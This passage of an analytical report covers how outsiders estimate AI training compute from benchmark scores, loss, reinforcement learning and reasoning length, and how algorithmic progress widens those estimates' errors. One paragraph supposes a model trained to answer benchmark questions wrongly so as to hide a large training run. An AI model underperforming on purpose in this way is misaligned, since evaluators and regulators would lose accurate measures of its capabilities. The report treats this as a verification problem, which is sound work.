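A score of 100% puts no upper limit on the estimate of a model's ability, because a model slightly too good for the benchmark gets the same score as a much better one. The Bayesian fit can't use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, such as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% by itself implies an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would imply 22 points. Tim H (2026) identified this choice as a weakness of the new index in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

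Harder benchmarks avoid the ceiling but have their own calibration problem. When a benchmark is new, few models do well on it, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. A model that does well on one would then look more capable than it is, and a compute estimate based on that score would be too high.

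### Contamination

A model may score well because its training data contained the test questions. If it could answer 50% of the questions on its own but had memorized the answers to a random tenth of all the questions, it would score 55%. On GPQA Diamond, the extra 5 points would again look like the effect of 2.6 times as much compute.

Deliberate contamination can raise scores far more. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions and got scores on par with GPT-4's. Pretraining the base model, Llama 2 13B, took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so a compute estimate based on those scores would have been more than 100 times too high.

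Rewording also defeats the simplest safeguard, searching the training data for exact strings from the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on how AI agents exploit shortcuts, lists other ways test information can reach a model. Training data may include datasets derived from a benchmark, or samples that share a source with its questions. A developer can also test many versions of a model on the same benchmark and keep the best one, which raises the score even if no test question was in the training data.

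Developers can search for overlap more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Outsiders rarely have the training data this requires, but they can write new questions of similar difficulty and see whether the score falls. Taking the median over many benchmarks, as Epoch AI did, also limits the error if only a few of them have leaked.

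### Practice on the test task

A developer can also raise scores legitimately by training on tasks that resemble the test. For example, it can add multiple-choice exams to the training data before a multiple-choice benchmark, or thousands of school mathematics problems before a mathematics test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) argues that this distorts comparisons between models even when no test question has leaked.

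Their correction is to fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it, so that all have had similar preparation. Newer models had outscored older ones with the same pretraining compute, but after this fine-tuning the advantage largely disappeared. Anyone with the weights can apply the correction with fairly little compute, but for a closed model, the provider has to allow fine-tuning.

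Even moderate practice on problems like those in a benchmark can make a model look as if it was trained with much more compute. MATH Level 5 scores tend to rise 17 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so if practice adds 10 points, the model would appear to have used 3.9 times as much compute as it did.

Uneven scores can be a warning sign. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. If the three scales match, the 6-point gap between mathematics and software engineering corresponds to a factor of 3 to 5 in compute, even though the same training run produced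 both abilities. Specialization, practice and contamination can all cause such gaps, and a reader can't identify the cause from the scores alone.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimize for benchmarks. Developers may also report only their best results. Epoch AI can reduce the effect of this selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores.

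### Distillation and synthetic data

A model can also gain ability from compute used to train another model. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher, often by matching the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible token, which contain more information than the single correct token in ordinary text. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Assuming that similar performance requires similar compute would lead to an estimate about 33 times DistilBERT's own training compute.

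Synthetic data has a similar effect, and generating it can take much less compute than training the model that generates it. Microsoft's phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, many of them from GPT-4o. By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, that took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training GPT-4o took about 45 times as much compute as training phi-4, if Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right.

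A correction for distillation would have to add the compute used to train the teacher and produce its outputs to the student's own training compute. One teacher can have many students, so adding its full training compute to each would count it many times. The teacher may also belong to another company, in which case even the student developer's complete records would not include the compute that went into the teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes training on the outputs of stronger laboratories' models as one way for laboratories with less compute to catch up.

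Ho and colleagues removed distilled models before relating ability to compute. This is sensible for calibration, but it works only if developers disclose the distillation. If a family's smaller models secretly learned from the largest one, they would perform better than their compute predicts, and the family's value of k would be too low. The low value for Llama 3.1 fits that pattern, but Ho and colleagues know of no distillation in its smaller models and could not explain the value.

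### Unexpectedly high and low scores

Suppose a developer claims 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model, but the estimate from its benchmark scores is 3.8 × 10²⁵. The estimate is 7.6 times the claim, a larger gap than the usual error of Epoch AI's method. The developer may have understated its compute, but distillation alone could also explain the gap, as could better algorithms, long reasoning or heavy training on similar tasks. The scores are a good reason to ask the developer about the training data and any teacher models, and the answers may be easier to check than the compute figure.

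Low scores are even weaker evidence that a developer used little compute. GPT-4's ability of 1.60 is slightly below the 1.66 of GPT-4o mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI released 16 months later. The scores alone would suggest that GPT-4 used less compute, but its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4o mini's probably took far less. Poor data, outdated methods and an unsuitable balance between parameters and tokens can waste compute. A model trained for a narrow field such as biology may also do badly on general benchmarks.

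A model can score below its actual ability. Denain found that some weaker models did worse than random guessing on GPQA Diamond because they misunderstood the question format. A developer that wanted to hide a large training run could train its model to answer some benchmark questions wrongly, or offer outsiders only a restricted version. Someone with the weights might recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, but would not know whether they had recovered all of it.

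Scores therefore can't set an upper limit on training compute. They could set a lower limit only if outsiders knew the least compute that could produce them, and that minimum keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods.

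## How much does algorithmic progress widen the error of these checks?

Estimates of training compute from loss or benchmark scores, unlike those calculated from parameters and tokens, depend on how good the developer's methods were. A developer with better data or a better architecture can get the same result from fewer operations.

Researchers describe this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained over a reference method:

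C_eff = g × C,

where C is the number of operations and g is the efficiency gain. If the reference method needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some loss and a new method needs 10²⁴, g is 5. On a chart of capability against compute, like those in Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress, the new method shifts the curve to the left by that factor.

Loss and scores compare a model with reference models, so outsiders can use them to estimate only C_eff. They then have to divide by g to get the actual compute, so if their value for g is wrong by some factor, their compute estimate will be off by the same factor. Suppose a model performs as well as the reference method would with 10²⁶ FLOP. Its training took 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if g is 3, but 10²⁵ if g is 10. Outsiders who assume too small a g will overestimate compute, which may explain why, as Kaplan reports, public estimates for Claude models have typically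 been too high.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from the losses of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They took Hoffmann's loss formula and replaced the parameters N and tokens D with effective quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(a × t) and D_eff = D × e^(b × t),

where t is the number of years since a reference date. A model of fixed size therefore counts as a larger one each year. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. If effective parameters doubled every 12 months and effective data every 24, effective compute would double every 8.

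They compared about 90 versions of this formula and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved roughly every 8 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 3 each year. The 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall by a factor of between 64 and 1.5.

The Rosetta Stone paper gives a faster rate. Ho and colleagues found that q, the efficiency term in its formula ability = k × ln C + q, rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. With their average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of

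exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The uncertainty in k matters here too. The Llama 2 value gives a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 value a twentyfold one.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough test of these rates. Its ability implies about 18 times the effective compute of GPT-4, from two years earlier, while its actual compute is estimated at 3 times GPT-4's. If algorithmic progress were threefold a year, GPT-4.5 would have used about twice GPT-4's actual compute, which is close to the estimate. At sixfold a year, it would have used only half as much as GPT-4. One likely reason for this mismatch is that the sixfold rate includes gains from reasoning, which GPT-4.5 lacked. Every model that raised the ability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

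Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their formula separates the effects of compute, release period and developer:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder.

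Dividing any of the last three terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an efficiency gain. The gain shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between the first and last of the three periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.4-fold a year. But the term is 0.70 for the middle period and 0.69 for the last, so the whole gain came between the first and middle periods. An outsider who applied a steady 3.4-fold annual rate between the middle and last periods would be correcting for progress that the fit does not show.

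*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, based on models from 2023 to 2025. For a given capability level, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fits a line through them. The compute needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

### The Densing Law

Another well-known trend looks just as fast but concerns parameters rather than compute. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted curves that predict benchmark scores from size. They defined a model's capability density as

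density = effective parameters / actual parameters,

where the effective parameters are the number that a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to get the same scores. Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The version later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models and gives 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density rises 11-fold in a year.

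Developers can raise density by training a small model for longer as well as by improving methods, so an 11-fold rise in density does not imply an 11-fold fall in training compute. The refitted version of Hoffmann's formula predicts the same loss for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens as for one with 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. The smaller model would have a density of 2.9 without any improvement in methods, and training it would take five times as much compute as training the larger one. If developers had mostly been training small models for longer, correcting a compute estimate with the Densing Law would therefore divide it by far too much.

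### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Period | Measure held fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012 to 2023 | Loss on standard texts | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models up to 2025 | Ability across benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022 to 2025 | MMLU-Pro score | About 3.4-fold | Not given per year |
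| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2023 to 2025 | Combined capability score | 16-fold to 60-fold | |

The estimates partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper covers only pretraining, while the others include some of the gains from later stages. The catch-up rate describes developers who repeat an achievement, and it depends on how efficient the original model was. If the first model to reach some level used compute wastefully, later models will seem to show enormous progress. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

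Pruning and distillation can exaggerate the catch-up rate too. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. The lower figure is for Minitron 4B, which NVIDIA made by pruning and distilling a much larger model. The figure evidently leaves out the larger model's training compute, since by the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens.

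Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. But the developers with the most compute may have the best methods too, and both compute and methods improve over time, so their effects can't be cleanly separated in the data. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than the formula implies.

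Evidence from the cost of running models supports the slower estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. That figure is for running models, not training them, but smaller models reduce both costs.

Summaries of this research give very different ranges for the rate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold. Epoch AI's newsletter, which presents its writer's personal view, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

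### The error from an old calibration

A range of 3-fold to 10-fold a year includes most of the central estimates. The uncertainty compounds with the age of the reference models:

| Age of the reference models | Efficiency gain to divide by | Highest compute estimate divided by lowest | Same ratio if the yearly gain is between 2 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 to 3.2 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 1 year | 3 to 10 | 3.3 | 25 |
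| 2 years | 9 to 100 | 11 | 625 |
| 3 years | 27 to 1,000 | 37 | About 16,000 |

An outsider who assumed a 3-fold annual gain when the true rate was 10-fold would overestimate compute by a factor of 3.3 with year-old reference models and 11 with two-year-old ones. Assuming a rate in the middle of the range, about 5.5-fold, would limit the error to a factor of 1.8 after one year and 3.3 after two.

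This error adds to the others. In Epoch AI's tests, estimates from benchmark scores had a 90% range of about a factor of 5. If 3 to 10 is also treated as a 90% range and the errors are independent, the combined factor is 5.6 with year-old reference models and 7.5 with two-year-old ones. With the newsletter's wider interval, the combined factor is about 14 with year-old models. These totals count some of the error twice, because the models in Epoch AI's tests also differed in efficiency.

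### Differences between developers at the same date

Up-to-date reference models would remove the error from aging, but not the error from differences between developers. Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that Microsoft used it 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's advantage probably comes in large part from training on synthetic data from stronger models, as it did with phi-4. The differences are also hard to measure for closed developers. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to 79.

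Part of that uncertainty comes from the compute figures, which for closed models are unofficial estimates. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate that it used 3 times GPT-4's compute implies about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 66 times lower. Overestimating compute by that much would make OpenAI look much less efficient than it is.

Models from the same developer also differ in how efficiently they use compute. After accounting for compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. A compute estimate that assumes typical efficiency would therefore be within a factor of about 6 of the true value for four in five models. Some of this spread comes from specialization. The ratio was 186 on MATH Level 5, a test on which developers may have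 focused their efforts.

The 50-fold saving that Magic reports over V4-Pro's base model shows how large the gap between two developers can be. Magic measured both models in bits per byte on held-out text, then used its own scaling law to work out how much compute its method would need to reach V4-Pro's loss. It did the same for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra:

| Held-out text | V4-Pro's compute relative to Magic's | Nemotron 3 Ultra's compute relative to Magic's |
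|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 47 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 48 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 15 |

An outsider who calibrated on V4-Pro and then tested Magic's model would overestimate that model's compute 21-fold using mathematics papers and 120-fold using computer science papers. Magic's model therefore has no single effective compute, even relative to one other model. Nemotron and V4-Pro look equally efficient on code, but Nemotron looks more than eight times as efficient on worked mathematics. Kimi K3 generated those worked solutions, so models trained on similar synthetic reasoning may have had an advantage.

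The multipliers are also sensitive to small errors in the loss. The loss of Magic's model on private code fell from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte when the company used ten times as much compute. At that slope, an error of 0.001 in V4-Pro's measured loss would change its multiplier by about a third. This is too little to explain a 50-fold gap, but it would matter when comparing two similar models.

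Gains at other laboratories seem smaller. Magic infers from Moonshot's figures that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released about a year earlier, and from Meta's figures that Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. An outsider who used Kimi K2 as the reference would make a much smaller error with either model than with Magic's.

### How much of the gain comes from data

An outsider with a model's weights can examine its architecture but not its training text. Patel and Han tested how much each contributes by training small models with every combination of yearly recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

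At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years. If the result holds for large models, most of the efficiency gain comes from better data, which an outsider can't see in the finished model. Two models with identical configuration files could therefore differ 12-fold in g.

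The result may not hold for large models, though. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to spare, so their developers have to choose the text carefully, while a large model can absorb poorer text and still learn from the useful parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which developers then have to repeat. An outsider who divided a frontier model's effective compute by 12 to allow for better data might therefore underestimate the compute actually used.

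The 44-fold total is only 1.9-fold a year, well below the rates measured on larger models, perhaps partly because some improvements do little at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Gains that grow with scale

An improvement can have a different g at different amounts of compute. Suppose the loss above its minimum falls in proportion to C^(−p) with an old method and C^(−r) with a new one, where r is larger than p. The gain then grows with compute:

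g(C) ∝ C^(r/p − 1).

If p is 0.08 and r is 0.10, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. Over five tenfold increases, the gain grows about 18-fold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) looked for such gains by comparing transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with older LSTM networks. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Most other changes tested, including newer activation functions and normalization, each gave less than a twofold gain and helped about equally at every scale.

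They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, balancing parameters and tokens better gives a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else gives a 2.6-fold gain. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations give a gain of only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

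Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The results for 2023 therefore depend on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. In the example above, changing r from 0.10 to 0.104 would raise the gain over that range from 18-fold to 32-fold.

The gain from a mixture of experts is similarly uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assume it is a factor of 2 at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both studies the gain grew with compute. An outsider checking a model like V4-Pro against dense models such as Llama 3 would have to choose among these figures, and the choice could change the compute estimate tenfold. Forethought also cites evidence that the benefit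 of filtering data shrinks with scale, so the correction for scale can go in either direction.

Testing a developer's methods on small models can therefore give the wrong g for the large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a made-up example in which a mixture of experts gives a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. An outsider who measured 1.1 in small runs and used it for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would estimate 3.6 × 10²⁵. The right gain depends on the actual compute, which is the unknown, so the outsider has to find the value of C that satisfies

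C × g(C) = C_eff.

Davidson also shows that a yearly gain can have two values, depending on the amount of compute at which it is measured. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and the 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ to match the newer model, a gain of 3.3. If the company instead used its 2026 methods with 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5. Davidson prefers the lower figure for predicting progress without more compute. The higher figure is correct for checking the 2026 model because it applies at that model's scale. Dividing 10²⁶ by 2.5 would give an estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third too high.

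The choice of reference method also affects how quickly a calibration goes out of date. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays flat relative to ordinary transformers, because the paper assumes a constant 2-fold gain over transformers. A rate that includes the switch from LSTMs is therefore a poor guide to the gap between two recent transformers. For such a pair, the correction could be much smaller than 3-fold a year, unless the newer model's developer had also found better data.

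### What would reduce the error

New reference models, trained with current methods at close to the claimed scale, would remove most of the error that comes from using old reference models and from extrapolating, but they would be expensive. Magic spent about $0.5 million to match V4-Pro with roughly half of GPT-3's compute, and about $4 million on a run ten times larger. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $25 million, and fitting a curve takes several runs. Smaller runs would be cheaper but would require more extrapolation. Whoever trained the reference models would also have to be about as efficient as the developer being checked, and outsiders may not know the best methods.

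If the developer disclosed its recipe and data, outsiders could measure g on smaller versions of the model, using several sizes to see whether g grows with scale. The data would probably be the hardest part to obtain, and also the most important if Patel and Han's result carries over to larger models.

Davidson wants AI companies to publish how much compute their previous methods would need to match a new model, along with the same comparison at the older model's scale. The comparison at the new model's scale would give outsiders the g they need. But a developer could hide compute by overstating its gain. If it claimed a 10-fold gain when the true gain was 3-fold, the model's training compute would look 3.3 times smaller than it was. Outsiders would therefore still need to test the claim.

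Comparing two models from the same developer avoids the problem if both used the same data and methods, because g cancels out. The developer would have to show that the data and methods were the same, because Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences between models from the same company.

Outsiders can also rely more on checks of size. Counting the parameters in published weights needs no efficiency correction. For closed models, outsiders can estimate size from recall of obscure facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that this recall has barely changed over time at a given size. By contrast, if density kept rising 11-fold a year, a size estimate based on ordinary benchmarks could be 11 times too high after one year. But a better size estimate only improves N in the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, and inferring D from the model's loss still requires knowing g.

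## How do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning loosen the link between scores and pretraining compute?

Like efficient pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning can make a model score higher than its pretraining compute suggests. RL adds training compute that the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D leaves out, and it can raise scores more than the same compute would in pretraining. Longer reasoning raises scores without further training. The two usually occur together because developers use RL to teach models to reason at length. A claim about total training compute should include RL compute but exclude test-time compute, which a model uses when answering.

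### Counting RL compute

During RL, the model writes several attempts at each task. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compare each attempt's score with the average for the same task. If a correct answer earns 1 point and 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts get +0.75 and the others get −0.25. The update then makes the better attempts more likely. If all 16 are correct, every difference is zero and the model can't learn from them, so the final recipe drops such tasks from the update, even though generating the attempts used compute.

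The total is roughly

C_RL ≈ (2 + 6u) × N × T,

where N is the number of active parameters, T the number of generated tokens and u the share of those tokens that go into updates. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes 6. The count of 10 given earlier includes 2 more for a reference model, which Khatri and colleagues do without. If the developer discards half the attempts, every token used in an update costs 10 operations per parameter even without a reference model, because the model had to write two tokens for each one it learned from.

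Most of their experiments use an 8-billion-parameter model. Each training step has 48 problems with 16 attempts each, and an attempt can have up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 of solution. A step therefore generates at most 11 million tokens, which takes 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 8 operations per parameter per token. Their longest run with this model took 7,400 steps, which would come to at most 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP at the default batch size, or 1.3 × 10²² with batches 2.5 times larger, which they also tested. Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so this RL run would add less than 2% to that.

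Estimating the same run's compute from chip time would greatly overstate it. The run took 100,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. If each GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chips could have performed 9 × 10²³ operations in that time, so the run used only around 1% of their capacity. Low utilization is common when a model generates text, because memory speed is the main limit. A developer who converted the chip time to FLOP at 40% utilization, a plausible figure for pretraining, would overstate the RL compute by a factor of roughly 30 to 70.

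According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for the RL of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The percentage appears to be based on chip time, so the figure measured in operations was probably smaller. They also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

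Growth at that rate soon makes RL compute too large to ignore. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and uses 3.75% as much for RL, for a total of 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With ten times as much RL, the total would be 1.38 × 10²⁵, and with a hundred times as much, 4.75 × 10²⁵. The rule would give 10²⁵ in all three cases.

### Inferring RL compute from its results

If scores rose predictably with RL compute, an outsider might be able to work backward from the improvement. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve

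R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Success was measured on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

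Solving for compute gives

C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B).

The compute estimate depends heavily on the ceiling, which varies between training recipes. In one test, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Suppose R₀ is 0.20, B is 1 and the measured success rate is 0.50. Reaching that rate takes 2.7 times C_mid if the ceiling is 0.61, but 15 times C_mid if it is 0.52. An outsider who didn't know about the change in the final layer could be wrong by a factor of 5.5, even with the right value of C_mid.

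A high score after RL may come from a stronger pretrained model rather than more RL. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. The curve describes success on problems like those used in training, so it may not predict scores on unrelated benchmarks.

### Higher scores without more training

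OpenAI's o1 was an early demonstration of test-time compute. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes how o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose at a steady rate with the logarithm of the compute it used to answer.

That pattern alone doesn't show that the model was reasoning well. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that repeated guessing can produce a similar line over part of the range. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. This helps only if something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a program that runs the model's code. For a compute check, it makes little difference whether the extra points come from careful reasoning or many guesses, since neither involves training.

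In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much evaluators miss by limiting the number of tokens per task. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22%. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million.

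AISI also measured cybersecurity tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest ones first. AISI estimated that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week.

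Generating those tokens takes very little compute compared with training. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 50 million tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting attention, or around one two-millionth of its pretraining compute. But the additional tokens could change its score as much as pretraining with several times more compute would.

The size of the effect depends on the task and the model. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Newer models gain more from a higher limit than older ones, so no fixed adjustment to scores can correct for the extra tokens. AISI's estimate of recent progress in cybersecurity was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

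### Equal loss, very different scores

Neither RL nor the length of a model's answers affects its pretraining loss, so models with the same loss but different scores give the clearest evidence of their effects on scores. Kaplan compared the published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). 机器之心 lists the figures, and another Chinese outlet, 凤凰网科技, gives the same scores for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

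In Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute added an estimated 9 to 11 points. The last column below shows how many times more pretraining compute each score would imply at that rate.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Implied compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1 (reference) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 26 to 53 times GPT-4o's |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 100 to 280 times GPT-4o's |
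| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 8 to 13 times GPT-4o's |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 1 (reference) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.8 to 2.1 times 3.5 Sonnet's |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 9 to 15 times 3.5 Sonnet's |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is an informal name for the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet. Losses are comparable only within one company.)

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is the most striking. Under the earlier assumptions about OpenAI's loss curve, with a floor between 0.3 and 0.6, the fall in loss from 0.904 to 0.902 would mean only 2 to 4% more effective compute in pretraining, while the capability scores imply at least a hundredfold increase. Two models can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute if one is trained less efficiently. But to explain the difference between these estimates, OpenAI would need to have pretrained o3's base model about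 a hundred times less efficiently than GPT-4o's, which is hard to believe.

Scores can even rank models' pretraining compute in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which suggests that its pretraining used more effective compute, but it scores 12 points lower. Estimating compute from the benchmark scores would imply that o3's pretraining used 12 to 22 times as much compute as GPT-4.5's.

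These scores come from Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones. Epoch AI's independent ECI scores are 128.8 for GPT-4o, 137.6 for GPT-4.5, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. On Epoch AI's scores, o3 leads GPT-4o by 18 points rather than 22, which would still imply 46 to 107 times as much compute.

The gaps between open models with and without long reasoning are smaller. DeepSeek-V3 has an ECI of 133.1, and R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, has 139.7. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scores 139.0 in its July 2025 instruction-following version and 144.8 in its reasoning version. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scores 140.6, and the later Kimi K2 Thinking scores 146.1. Each gap is about 6 points, equivalent to 3 to 5 times as much pretraining compute. The gaps may be smaller than OpenAI's partly because some of the versions without long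 reasoning had also gone through RL.

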